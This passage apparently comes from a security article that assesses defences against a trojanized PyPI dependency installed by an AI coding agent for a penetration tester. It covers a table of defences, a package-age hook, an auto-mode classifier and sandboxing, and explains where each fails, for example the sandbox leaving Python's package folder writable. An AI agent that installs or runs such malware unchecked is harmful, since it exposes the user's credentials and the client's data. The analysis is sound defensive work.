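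| Telling the agent to check package sources | The official registry | Probably no protection |
| Checking the pip command | A normal server and an unfamiliar name | Probably no protection |
| Approving each command | Two ordinary commands that the tester requested | Probably no protection |
| Running the agent's commands in a sandbox | An unexpected request to contact a DNS service or Mapbox | Blocks the trojan if nobody allows the connection |
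| Using a disposable machine without credentials | A trojan with little to steal | Limits the damage |

YesWeHack's researchers stopped at the third row. Their checks took time and skill, and an equally busy tester might have read the exploit and checked nothing else.

Bagmar and Saraf's hook, which flags packages less than 30 days old, comes close to catching the attack, because frint had been on PyPI for about a month. But in the published outline, the hook checks only packages named in the command. The tester's agent would name requirements.txt, which doesn't list skytext. A better version would identify every package pip was about to install and check its age. It would also need a limit longer than 30 days, which would delay legitimate projects more often.

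Auto mode would probably allow the install too, because the project declares frint and the tester asked for it. The classifier might flag the exploit when the agent starts it, since it attacks a website, but the tester has a legitimate reason to run it and would presumably approve.

The sandbox gives the tester a real chance to catch the malware, because the hidden downloader has to contact Mapbox when it starts, and a website exploit has no obvious reason to load map data. But by then the malware has already changed the folder where Python keeps its packages. Developers often keep that folder inside the project, where the sandbox allows changes. If the tester later starts the same copy of Python in an ordinary terminal, the downloader can run again with full access to the computer.

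A tester who runs the exploit on a disposable machine can delete the altered files along with everything else on it. The trojan may run there, but it finds no browser passwords or cloud keys. It could still collect the client's address, which the exploit needs to work, and the result of the test, which the exploit produces.
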